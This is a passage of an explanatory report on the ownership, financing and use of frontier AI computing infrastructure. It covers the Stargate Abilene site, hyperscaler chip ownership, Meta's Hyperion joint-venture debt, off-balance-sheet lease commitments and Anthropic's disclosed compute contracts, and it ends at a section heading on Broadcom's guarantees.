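# Who pays for, owns and maintains the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI and safety research

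## What does AI compute consist of, and who owns it?

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. The word also covers the chips, buildings and power that supply it. The most capable models, known as frontier models, need so much of it that one campus can hold several hundred thousand chips, use more than a gigawatt of electricity and cost tens of billions of dollars. Private companies own most of this infrastructure and increasingly borrow to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, own very little of what they use. Governments own a small share of the world's AI machines and support some of the private ones with tax relief, land and grid capacity. University and safety researchers often work on machines owned by others.

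AI runs on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic it requires. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up most of the world's stock. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Because these chips differ a lot in speed, researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, bandwidth and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where the number of operations is usually the bottleneck, and rougher for other work.

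### The layers of a training site

A training site needs a large tract of land, a grid connection, a substation and, increasingly, its own generators. The buildings have electrical and cooling equipment and contain the accelerators, along with the network that connects them so that many thousands of chips can work on one model. Keeping the machines running also takes electricity, staff, repairs and software.

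These layers age at very different speeds. Land does not wear out, a substation or building shell can serve for decades, and accelerators last for years. Oracle's large cloud business offers some evidence of how many. Most of the Oracle GPUs whose rental contracts came up for renewal in the quarter to August 2026 were at least four years old, and Oracle renewed or resold that capacity at a 20% premium, according to the earnings remarks in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That is the seller's own account, in a year of tight supply, and companies disagree about how long a useful life to assume for a chip in their accounts. Electricity has no lifetime, since the operator uses it as it is bought.

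One building will probably house several generations of chips. If accelerators stay in service for five years, a building on a fifteen-year lease needs two complete replacements after the first set. Even a structurally sound building may not suit the later chips, because each generation packs more power into a rack. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports on an industry panel where operators discussed rebuilding the electrical systems of older halls and bringing 800-volt direct current closer to the computers.

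### Owner, operator, user and payer

A computing asset has an owner who holds title to it, an operator who runs it, a user who decides what work it does, and a payer who bears the cost. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs in its own data centre, it fills all four roles. At the site in Abilene, Texas, several companies fill them, and there is more than one owner.

Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. The buildings belong to a joint venture between Crusoe, which develops AI data centres, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and a smaller investor, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe (2025) described the venture as worth $15 billion. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes reports by the Financial Times and The Information that JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion of this in two loans and that Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about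 $5 billion in cash. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, lists eight buildings with 32 data halls and 300 megawatts (MW) of on-site generation, all on long-term lease to a single tenant.

That tenant is Oracle, which leased the site for 15 years and also owns the accelerators. In May 2025 it planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and rent the computing power to OpenAI. On those figures, the chips cost more than twice as much as everything around them, and they also age fastest.

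Crusoe and Oracle each operate part of the site. Paul Hastings (2024), the law firm that advised Crusoe, said Crusoe designed, built and managed the first two buildings, on the Lancium Clean Campus. Oracle runs the computing inside as part of its cloud (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026), and OpenAI uses it.

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the joint venture, and the joint venture repays JPMorgan. Siegler guessed in 2025 that much of OpenAI's money for this came from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Because Oracle signed the lease, it owes the rent for fifteen years whether or not OpenAI keeps paying for computing. The equipment in the building will probably not last that long.

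The user of a site can change. According to Siegler, Elon Musk's company xAI planned to use the Abilene site but left because construction was too slow, and Microsoft then had the chance to take the lease but declined. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had given up a plan to add 600 MW. Oracle called coverage of the site false, but OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said OpenAI had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took two new buildings next door, with their own 900 MW power plant. Newsday put the whole complex at ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts (GW).

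The OpenAI part of the campus is nearly complete and may already be finished. On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, counts all eight as running, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 MW of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Epoch AI inferred the status of the last two from satellite images. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also need seven more months. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings. The cost is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's figure for the whole site is lower than the $40 billion that press reports gave for the chips alone.

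Published power figures for the site also vary, from 824 MW to 1.2 GW, mostly because the lower figure covers only the computing equipment and the higher one includes cooling, lighting and other overheads. The electricity comes from the regional grid and Crusoe's gas plant. Oracle has described the plant as a backup, but Crusoe's chief data centre officer told Saxena's panel in September 2026 that it supplements a limited grid supply while the company waits for more.

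The same split between owner and user recurs across the Stargate programme. Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) covers seven American sites with at least five developers. Under the 2025 announcements, Oracle will own the hardware at five sites and SoftBank at two. OpenAI is the user at all seven.

### Who owns the world's accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, with nearly 4 million of those coming from Google's own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total.

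No public register of accelerators exists, so these shares are estimates. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the makers sold, mainly from their revenue and average prices, then divides the total among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to split that half. Bloomberg estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent Alphabet 5.6%.

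Finally, Epoch AI checks its estimates against capital expenditure, the money that companies report spending on long-lived assets. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. That is implausible during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also raised Oracle's share, because Oracle leases its buildings and so spends nearly all of its capital on equipment. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which is the main reason five companies that buy about half of Nvidia's output have 71% of total AI compute.

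I would trust the ranking more than the decimal places.

Epoch AI assigns ownership without legal or financial criteria, so a machine that a joint venture owns, or that a lender holds as collateral, can still count as the technology company's. It counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that supplies it. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to a server assembler, which can be months before a chip is in use. Epoch AI also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Its shares for AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, rest largely on estimates from 2024.

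Another weakness is that the ownership series ends in December 2025, because Epoch AI excluded the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. If it grew as fast in 2026, the 71% is based on only about a third of the compute that now exists. Nvidia also reported that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, which is a small sign that concentration may have stopped rising.

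### Who uses them

Ownership shares are a poor guide to who is training frontier models, because the owners rent out so much of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the best figures on use and covers five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
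| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how long new chips take to start work. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which leaves 16 million in operation and puts the three developers' share at 22%. A delay of two quarters leaves 12 million and raises their share to 30%. Adding DeepMind and Meta's laboratory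 brings the total to 38% with the shorter delay, or just over half with the longer one.

The rest of the world's compute is used for other work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta runs large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI companies and users of openly available models use another part, though nobody has published a full breakdown.

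The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in 2025 could explain the gap, but the memo is weak evidence because it comes from a rival.

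It is also unclear whether to count compute as the developer's or the cloud company's when Microsoft or Amazon serves an OpenAI or Anthropic model to its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. The choice doesn't affect who owns the compute, since cloud partners own nearly all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

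The division between these roles shifted during 2026. Until then, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its machines. It has since agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright. Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing roughly fourfold a year, compared with threefold worldwide, so their share has probably risen since the table's date.

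### From public to private machines

Governments and universities once owned the largest AI machines. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks this change in a dataset of 500 systems, each of which started with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

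According to Epoch AI, public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while the capacity of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference reversed the public and private shares.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and adding one more large system could change the totals. The shift toward private ownership is more certain than the exact percentages. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are more likely to be private and the true shift may be larger. The data stop in March 2025, before any building at Abilene opened.

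Pilz and colleagues classify a system as public/private if owners from both sectors share it or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project. That category includes the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and run with American partners. The dataset lists Abilene as private, although the city council granted the project an 85% tax abatement, according to a KUT News report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Data centers and the local housing market*.

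Mixed ownership is a useful name for more arrangements than that category allows. One is a private machine with public support, as at Abilene, where the public gives up revenue and gets no title. Another is a public machine with a private partner, where a government owns or co-owns a supercomputer and a company builds, hosts or runs it. A third is public access to a private machine, as when a university rents time from a cloud company. The university uses the machine and usually pays for that use, but the machine still counts as private.

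## How do the largest technology companies pay for data centres?

Until 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Their spending has since outgrown that cash. The financial magazine Barron's, in a tally that Mint carried in November 2026, puts the four companies' capital expenditure at $730 billion for the year and expects more than $1 trillion in 2027. Adding Oracle and the neoclouds (younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators) would bring the 2027 figure to about $1.6 trillion. To cover the gap, the companies sell bonds and shares. They also form separate companies with investment firms, which borrow money, build data centres and lease them to the technology companies.

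### When spending overtook cash

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. While it stays positive, a company can build without outside money. Meta's free cash flow was $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when its operations brought in $30.0 billion and it spent $19.4 billion on capital expenditure (Meta, 2025). It was $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third, when operations brought in $32.8 billion and capital expenditure was $34.9 billion (Meta, 2026). From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, operating cash grew by 9% and capital expenditure by 80%.

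The four companies spent a combined $207 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to the Financial Times. Finance.ua's summary of the FT's report, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, also gives each company's free cash flow. The table combines these figures with the spending and targets in Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* and with Meta's own results.

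| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Full-year capital expenditure target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The targets add up to between $725 billion and $735 billion, in line with the Barron's tally, although Microsoft's target may cover a different twelve months because its financial year ends in June. Microsoft had just cut its target by $5 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). That article puts Amazon's cash burn at $42.4 billion over twelve months, most of it in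 the third quarter.

Negative free cash flow makes these companies dependent on investors for as long as they keep building at this pace, but it does not mean that they are about to run out of money. Meta still held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029. The forecast assumes that capital expenditure will grow more slowly while operating cash flow keeps rising. Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold these companies' debt.

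### Bonds and shares

A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest and to return the principal on a fixed date. Buyers have a claim on the company as a whole, so Meta must repay its bonds even if the data centre they paid for stands empty. The debt appears on the company's balance sheet. Agencies such as S&P rate how likely the company is to repay. A weaker rating usually raises the credit spread, which is the extra interest the company pays compared with a safe benchmark such as US Treasury bonds. Investors measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

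Wells Fargo estimates that the bond market has financed about a third of AI capital expenditure in 2026, a larger share than in the shale oil boom or the telecoms expansion of the late 1990s. The companies' own bond sales roughly support that estimate. By Brill's count, Amazon has raised about $99 billion this year and Alphabet about $80 billion, including bonds in foreign currencies, while Meta and Oracle have raised $25 billion each. Brill writes that Microsoft had issued no debt, but Mint reports that it closed a $25 billion bond sale in November. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have therefore raised about $229 billion, or 31% of their expected capital expenditure, though companies can also use bond money to repay older debt.

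Borrowing on this scale is recent. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds in all of 2025. Amazon alone has sold almost as much in 2026. The US Federal Reserve uses a broader measure that includes all debt tied to advanced computing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Fed's total as more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

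The companies have also turned to shareholders for money. Alphabet planned to sell about $85 billion of securities. Meta announced an equity sale of about $97 billion, with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and is creating a class of non-voting shares partly to raise more money. Selling shares adds no debt, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of future profits.

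Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, which Brill compares with a $323 billion rise in their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. That comparison makes the borrowing look less worrying, but it leaves out depreciation, a cost that a company cannot ignore for long if it has to keep replacing its chips. In November 2026 S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA rating to negative, citing a "dramatic increase" in leverage and saying that free cash flow would probably stay negative beyond 2028. By then investors were already demanding more interest on AI-related debt in general.

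### How a separate company borrows instead

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without borrowing in its own name, through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). This is a separate company that owns particular assets and borrows against them. Energy companies have financed pipelines and power plants this way for half a century. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* and the BIS analysis describe the version for data centres, which usually works like this:

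1. The hyperscaler and an investment firm form a joint venture. The investment firm takes the majority and the hyperscaler a minority stake. The joint venture owns a project company, which holds the land and buildings.
2. Both partners put in equity. The hyperscaler may contribute land and half-finished buildings, while the investment firm contributes cash.
3. The vehicle, or a company on the investment firm's side of it, borrows the rest from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions.
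4. The project company builds the data centre. The hyperscaler usually bears the cost of overruns and delays.
5. The hyperscaler leases the finished site, often under a "triple-net" lease, which makes the tenant pay property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.
6. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

Lenders look mainly at who pays the rent. A lease to a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating lets a new company with no history borrow tens of billions of dollars. The hyperscaler gets its building without taking the debt onto its own books. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), this appeals to hyperscalers because it avoids raising the leverage ratios on which their credit ratings depend. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres worldwide will need $2.9 trillion through 2028, with about $1.5 trillion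 coming from outside investors and the rest from the hyperscalers' own cash flow.

### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, became the model for these deals. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, which also owns part of the Abilene buildings. The funds took 80% and Meta took 20%. Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash, according to Converge Digest's *Meta and Blue Owl Form 27B JV for Hyperion AI Data Center*. Meta put in land and unfinished buildings and received a one-time payment of $3 billion from the venture, so the deal initially increased its cash.

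According to ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, a law firm's guide, Morgan Stanley raised more than $27 billion of the debt, alongside about $2.5 billion of equity. The bond manager PIMCO was the main buyer of the debt, and BlackRock also took part. S&P rated the notes A+. They paid about 2.25 percentage points more than Treasury bonds, and the borrower will repay them gradually by 2049.

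The borrower is Beignet Investor LLC. ArentFox Schiff describes it as the joint venture itself, but Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised Morgan Stanley, says that Blue Owl's funds sold the securities to invest the proceeds in the venture. That would put the debt one level above the venture, on Blue Owl's side. It would also explain how Blue Owl could contribute $7 billion in cash when the whole deal contained only about $2.5 billion of equity, because most of its contribution would have been borrowed.

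Debt makes up more than 90% of Hyperion's financing. For bonds backed by finished data centres, debt is usually 65 to 70% of the property's value, according to ArentFox Schiff, which calls even that equity cushion thin. Hyperion was still under construction. Lenders probably accepted so little equity because of what Meta had promised them.

One of Meta's promises was to rent the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised by the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare in *Marile companii tehnologice ascund angajamente de plată*, the lease starts in 2029, can run for up to 20 years and initially commits Meta to about $12.3 billion. That is less than half of the principal that Beignet has to repay, before interest. If Meta left after four years, the lenders would need a new tenant or a buyer.

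Meta's second promise, a residual value guarantee, covers that case for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta gives up a lease, certain conditions are met and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must make up part of the shortfall, up to the difference between an agreed threshold and the campus's fair value at the time.

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80%, and part of their investment comes from a $12.5 billion debt financing. The leases again run for four years, with four options to extend. The guarantee threshold starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta left while the threshold was still $13 billion and the campus was worth $9 billion, Meta would owe up to $4 billion. It would owe nothing if the campus was worth $14 billion. If nobody wanted the campus at all,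 Meta would owe up to $13 billion, which is more than the original debt.

The Financial Times called Meta's promise at Hyperion a "rock-hard commitment" to lease for at least 20 years. The lease legally runs for four years with options to extend, but the guarantee brings it closer to a 20-year commitment. Meta can leave cheaply if other companies want the building, but leaving would be expensive if demand for data centres had collapsed, which is when Meta would most want to leave.

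Meta still gets some flexibility from the short lease. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in October 2025 that such partnerships give Meta "option value for future compute needs", according to Computer Weekly's *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers*. Meta also keeps its borrowing capacity for other uses. Blue Owl and BlackRock own most of the buildings, but Meta decides how they are used. Under the El Paso terms, it manages construction and will be the only occupant at first.

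Borrowing indirectly means paying higher interest. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* estimates that financing Hyperion this way costs roughly $6.5 billion more than borrowing directly, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. The figure matches one percentage point a year on $27 billion for the 24 years to 2049. If it was calculated that way, it is too high, because the interest shrinks as the borrower repays principal. Meta also keeps much of the risk that a data centre owner would normally bear, because it has guaranteed the value of the campus for 16 years and owns a fifth of the venture.

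The ventures own the parts of a site that last longest. At El Paso, the $14 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, so the accelerators need separate financing. Other investors have set up similar vehicles that own chips. Hyperion has outgrown its original financing. In July 2026, Meta raised the campus's planned capacity to five gigawatts and its expected cost to more than $50 billion, nearly double the first estimate.

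### Leases that have not started

A company can be bound by a lease for years before the lease appears among its liabilities, because the American accounting rule ASC 842 puts an operating lease on the balance sheet only when the lease starts. Meta signed its Hyperion lease in 2025, but the lease starts in 2029. Until then, the commitment appears only in a footnote to the accounts. The rule has some logic, since the tenant doesn't yet have a building to use and the developer could still fail to deliver one.

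Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter filing, lists $183 billion of leases that had not started by March 31, 2026, and so were not yet recorded as liabilities. They begin at various dates up to 2036 and last up to 30 years. By the end of June, the total for leases not yet started was $347 billion, about four times Meta's long-term debt of $84 billion. Meta does not record its guarantee at Hyperion as a liability either, because it does not expect to have to pay it.

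A company that orders chips or electricity years ahead usually doesn't record the cost until the supplier delivers. Alphabet's contractual commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to $811 billion at the end of June, according to ARPU's *The Fine Print of the AI Buildout*. Some of its power contracts run until 2054, although the chips that will use that power have an accounting life of five or six years. Most of the power contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Alphabet pays whether or not it uses the electricity.

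In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal added up these promises at nine companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX. They came to about $3 trillion, mostly related to AI, or about three times what the companies owed on existing leases and long-term borrowing. Leases that had not started accounted for $1.2 trillion, roughly four times the figure a year earlier. Purchase commitments made up most of the rest, at nearly $1.9 trillion. Mint also ran the article, as *Why Big Tech's AI spending is $3 trillion higher than it seems*.

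The companies disclose these commitments, and many are for future purchases that would go through the accounts in the normal way, so the total is not $3 trillion of hidden debt. It also includes payments over decades without discounting them to today's value. Some spending may be counted twice, because Amazon can commit to buying chips from Nvidia while Nvidia commits to buying the parts for them. The total may also understate future spending, since Meta's initial commitment at Hyperion covers only the first four years and Meta will pay far more if it stays for twenty.

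The Federal Reserve's own count, published in November 2026, also exceeds $3 trillion, although it covers seven companies and includes residual value guarantees. The Fed likewise warns that these figures are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. Fed governor Michael Barr expects the same companies' balance-sheet debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, according to *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026).

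### Who carries the risk

The BIS analysis calls these structures "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work like debt but mostly stay off corporate balance sheets. The main risk it identifies is that trouble could spread, because the vehicles tie the hyperscalers to private credit funds and insurers, and banks supply the vehicles with credit lines. A vehicle might struggle to refinance its loans, or private lenders might pull back just as the market weakens. A hyperscaler might also have to pay on its guarantees. The analysis does not necessarily represent the views of the BIS.

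The companies argue that long-term investors are the right owners for long-lived buildings. Meta says partners bring speed and flexibility and diversify its sources of funding. In the El Paso announcement, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said companies were looking for "long-term strategic partners" for their most important projects. The argument has some merit, because a life insurer that must pay claims for decades can use twenty years of steady rent, and a company that borrows from several kinds of investor depends less on any one of them.

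Supporters also say the sums are small beside the companies' cash flow. Matt Britzman, an analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that the big four would bring in nearly $700 billion of operating cash in 2026 and spend just over $600 billion. Expected spending has since risen to $730 billion, which would eliminate that surplus unless operating cash is also higher than he forecast.

Outside ownership also spreads less risk than it appears to. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of Hyperion, but Meta has agreed to cover much of the loss if the campus falls in value, so the lenders' biggest exposure is to Meta itself. This matters most in a slump in AI demand, because the guarantee would fall due when Meta's own investments were doing badly and the company had lost value along with the campus.

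Barr considers direct losses on the debt still limited and worries more that hedge funds and other leveraged investors might have to sell quickly if AI shares fell. He also warns that opacity can make a selloff worse, because investors cannot easily tell who holds the risk. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against these leases. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of combined exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. Outsiders cannot trace all of it, because private credit terms are confidential and largely exempt from reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

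## How do AI developers get chips and buildings they do not own?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent chips and buildings because they cannot reassure lenders the way Meta can. Lenders financed Meta's Hyperion campus because Meta, which is rated AA, had promised to cover much of any loss. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post on the company's listing documents. The two developers sign long contracts with cloud companies and lease chips from vehicles that others have financed, often with a guarantee from the chip supplier.

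Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose its contracts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, a Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and listed on Nasdaq on November 19. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In a November 2 amendment to the prospectus, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases it had yet to pay for. About $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly four times its annual rate of spending in the first half.

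### Why the totals run from $417 billion to $901 billion

Anthropic redacted the total for its computing contracts in the October filing, so reporters added up the parts themselves and chose different ones. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, sorted the contracts by start date. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, separated cloud services from chip leases. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports a Reuters count from a confidential September draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports a MarketWatch estimate, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the most recent total.

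| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Forlini | Compute contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last 1 to 20 years |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud services only |
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Six partners, as of September, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
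| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud services plus chip leases |
| Up to $807 billion | IBTimes UK | MarketWatch's mix of firm commitments and possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | The Tech Portal | All purchases and leases in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | Mint | The same kind of total, slightly later |

Even the highest total leaves out another $150–175 billion in agreements without fixed dollar amounts. Forlini's date of December 31, 2025 for the $417 billion is doubtful because several of the largest contracts began only in spring 2026.

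The September figure, $518 billion, is the easiest to break down. Anthropic had promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. It owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases related to Broadcom, the American company that helps Google produce its TPUs. It might also spend up to $84.5 billion with xAI, now part of SpaceX, and a little over $20 billion on capacity from AMD. The first four amounts make up 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The SpaceX contracts are largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

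The count also left out two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, from which Anthropic agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips, and it was out of date within weeks. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that by November the commitments had risen to $121.3 billion for Google, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX, while Amazon's had stayed the same. Together, the four cloud contracts had grown by about $60 billion.

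Figures for the chip leases also differ. Forlini gives $125.2 billion, excluding interest, for a five-year lease, while Reuters found $161.2 billion in the draft. The $36 billion difference could be interest. It could also be an earlier batch of chips, since Broadcom had already helped arrange one lease of about that size.

Adding the lenders' money to any of these totals would count the same machines twice. If a financing vehicle borrows to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic, the vehicle reports the debt, Anthropic reports the rent and Broadcom reports its guarantee. But the rent repays the debt, and Broadcom pays only if the rent stops.

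### Anthropic Direct

Most of what Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft is for cloud services on take-or-pay terms. Anthropic told investors that if it spends less with Google by July 2033 than it promised, it "must pay Google the difference". Similar terms apply at Amazon until April 2036. Microsoft's contract runs to May 2033, and Anthropic can leave it only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

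These suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. They resell its Claude models to their customers and compete with it. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could put their own need for compute first, and that they could learn enough about its business to shape their strategies against it. Anthropic has written software that moves work between Trainium chips, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs in different clouds, so that it can do without any one supplier.

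Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's attempt to depend less on those clouds. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Others own the chips and usually the buildings, although Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Anthropic gains control over which chips go in and what runs on them. It expects Direct to become a growing share of its compute spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages", probably because it would no longer pay a cloud company's margin. According to Muppidi and Huang, it has hired data centre specialists, bought equipment to speed up construction and looked at converting old coal plants and factories. It expected to have more than 3.5 GW of capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

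When Anthropic leases chips and sites directly, it has to match contracts of very different lengths, which a cloud company would otherwise do for it. Under Anthropic Direct, the chip leases run for five years, while a site lease can run for twenty. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's contracts through other companies' filings and found one such site lease, for roughly 401 MW at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a former Bitcoin miner. TeraWulf is due to deliver the capacity over 2027 and 2028.

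If the tenant wanted fewer machines after the first five years, it could let the chip lease expire but would still owe rent on the site. The site lease would end in 2047 or 2048, but Anthropic's published total runs only to 2045, so that total may not include all the rent.

A long lease mainly benefits the landlord, because a data center developer such as TeraWulf can borrow far more easily against twenty years of promised rent than against five.

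### What Broadcom guarantees

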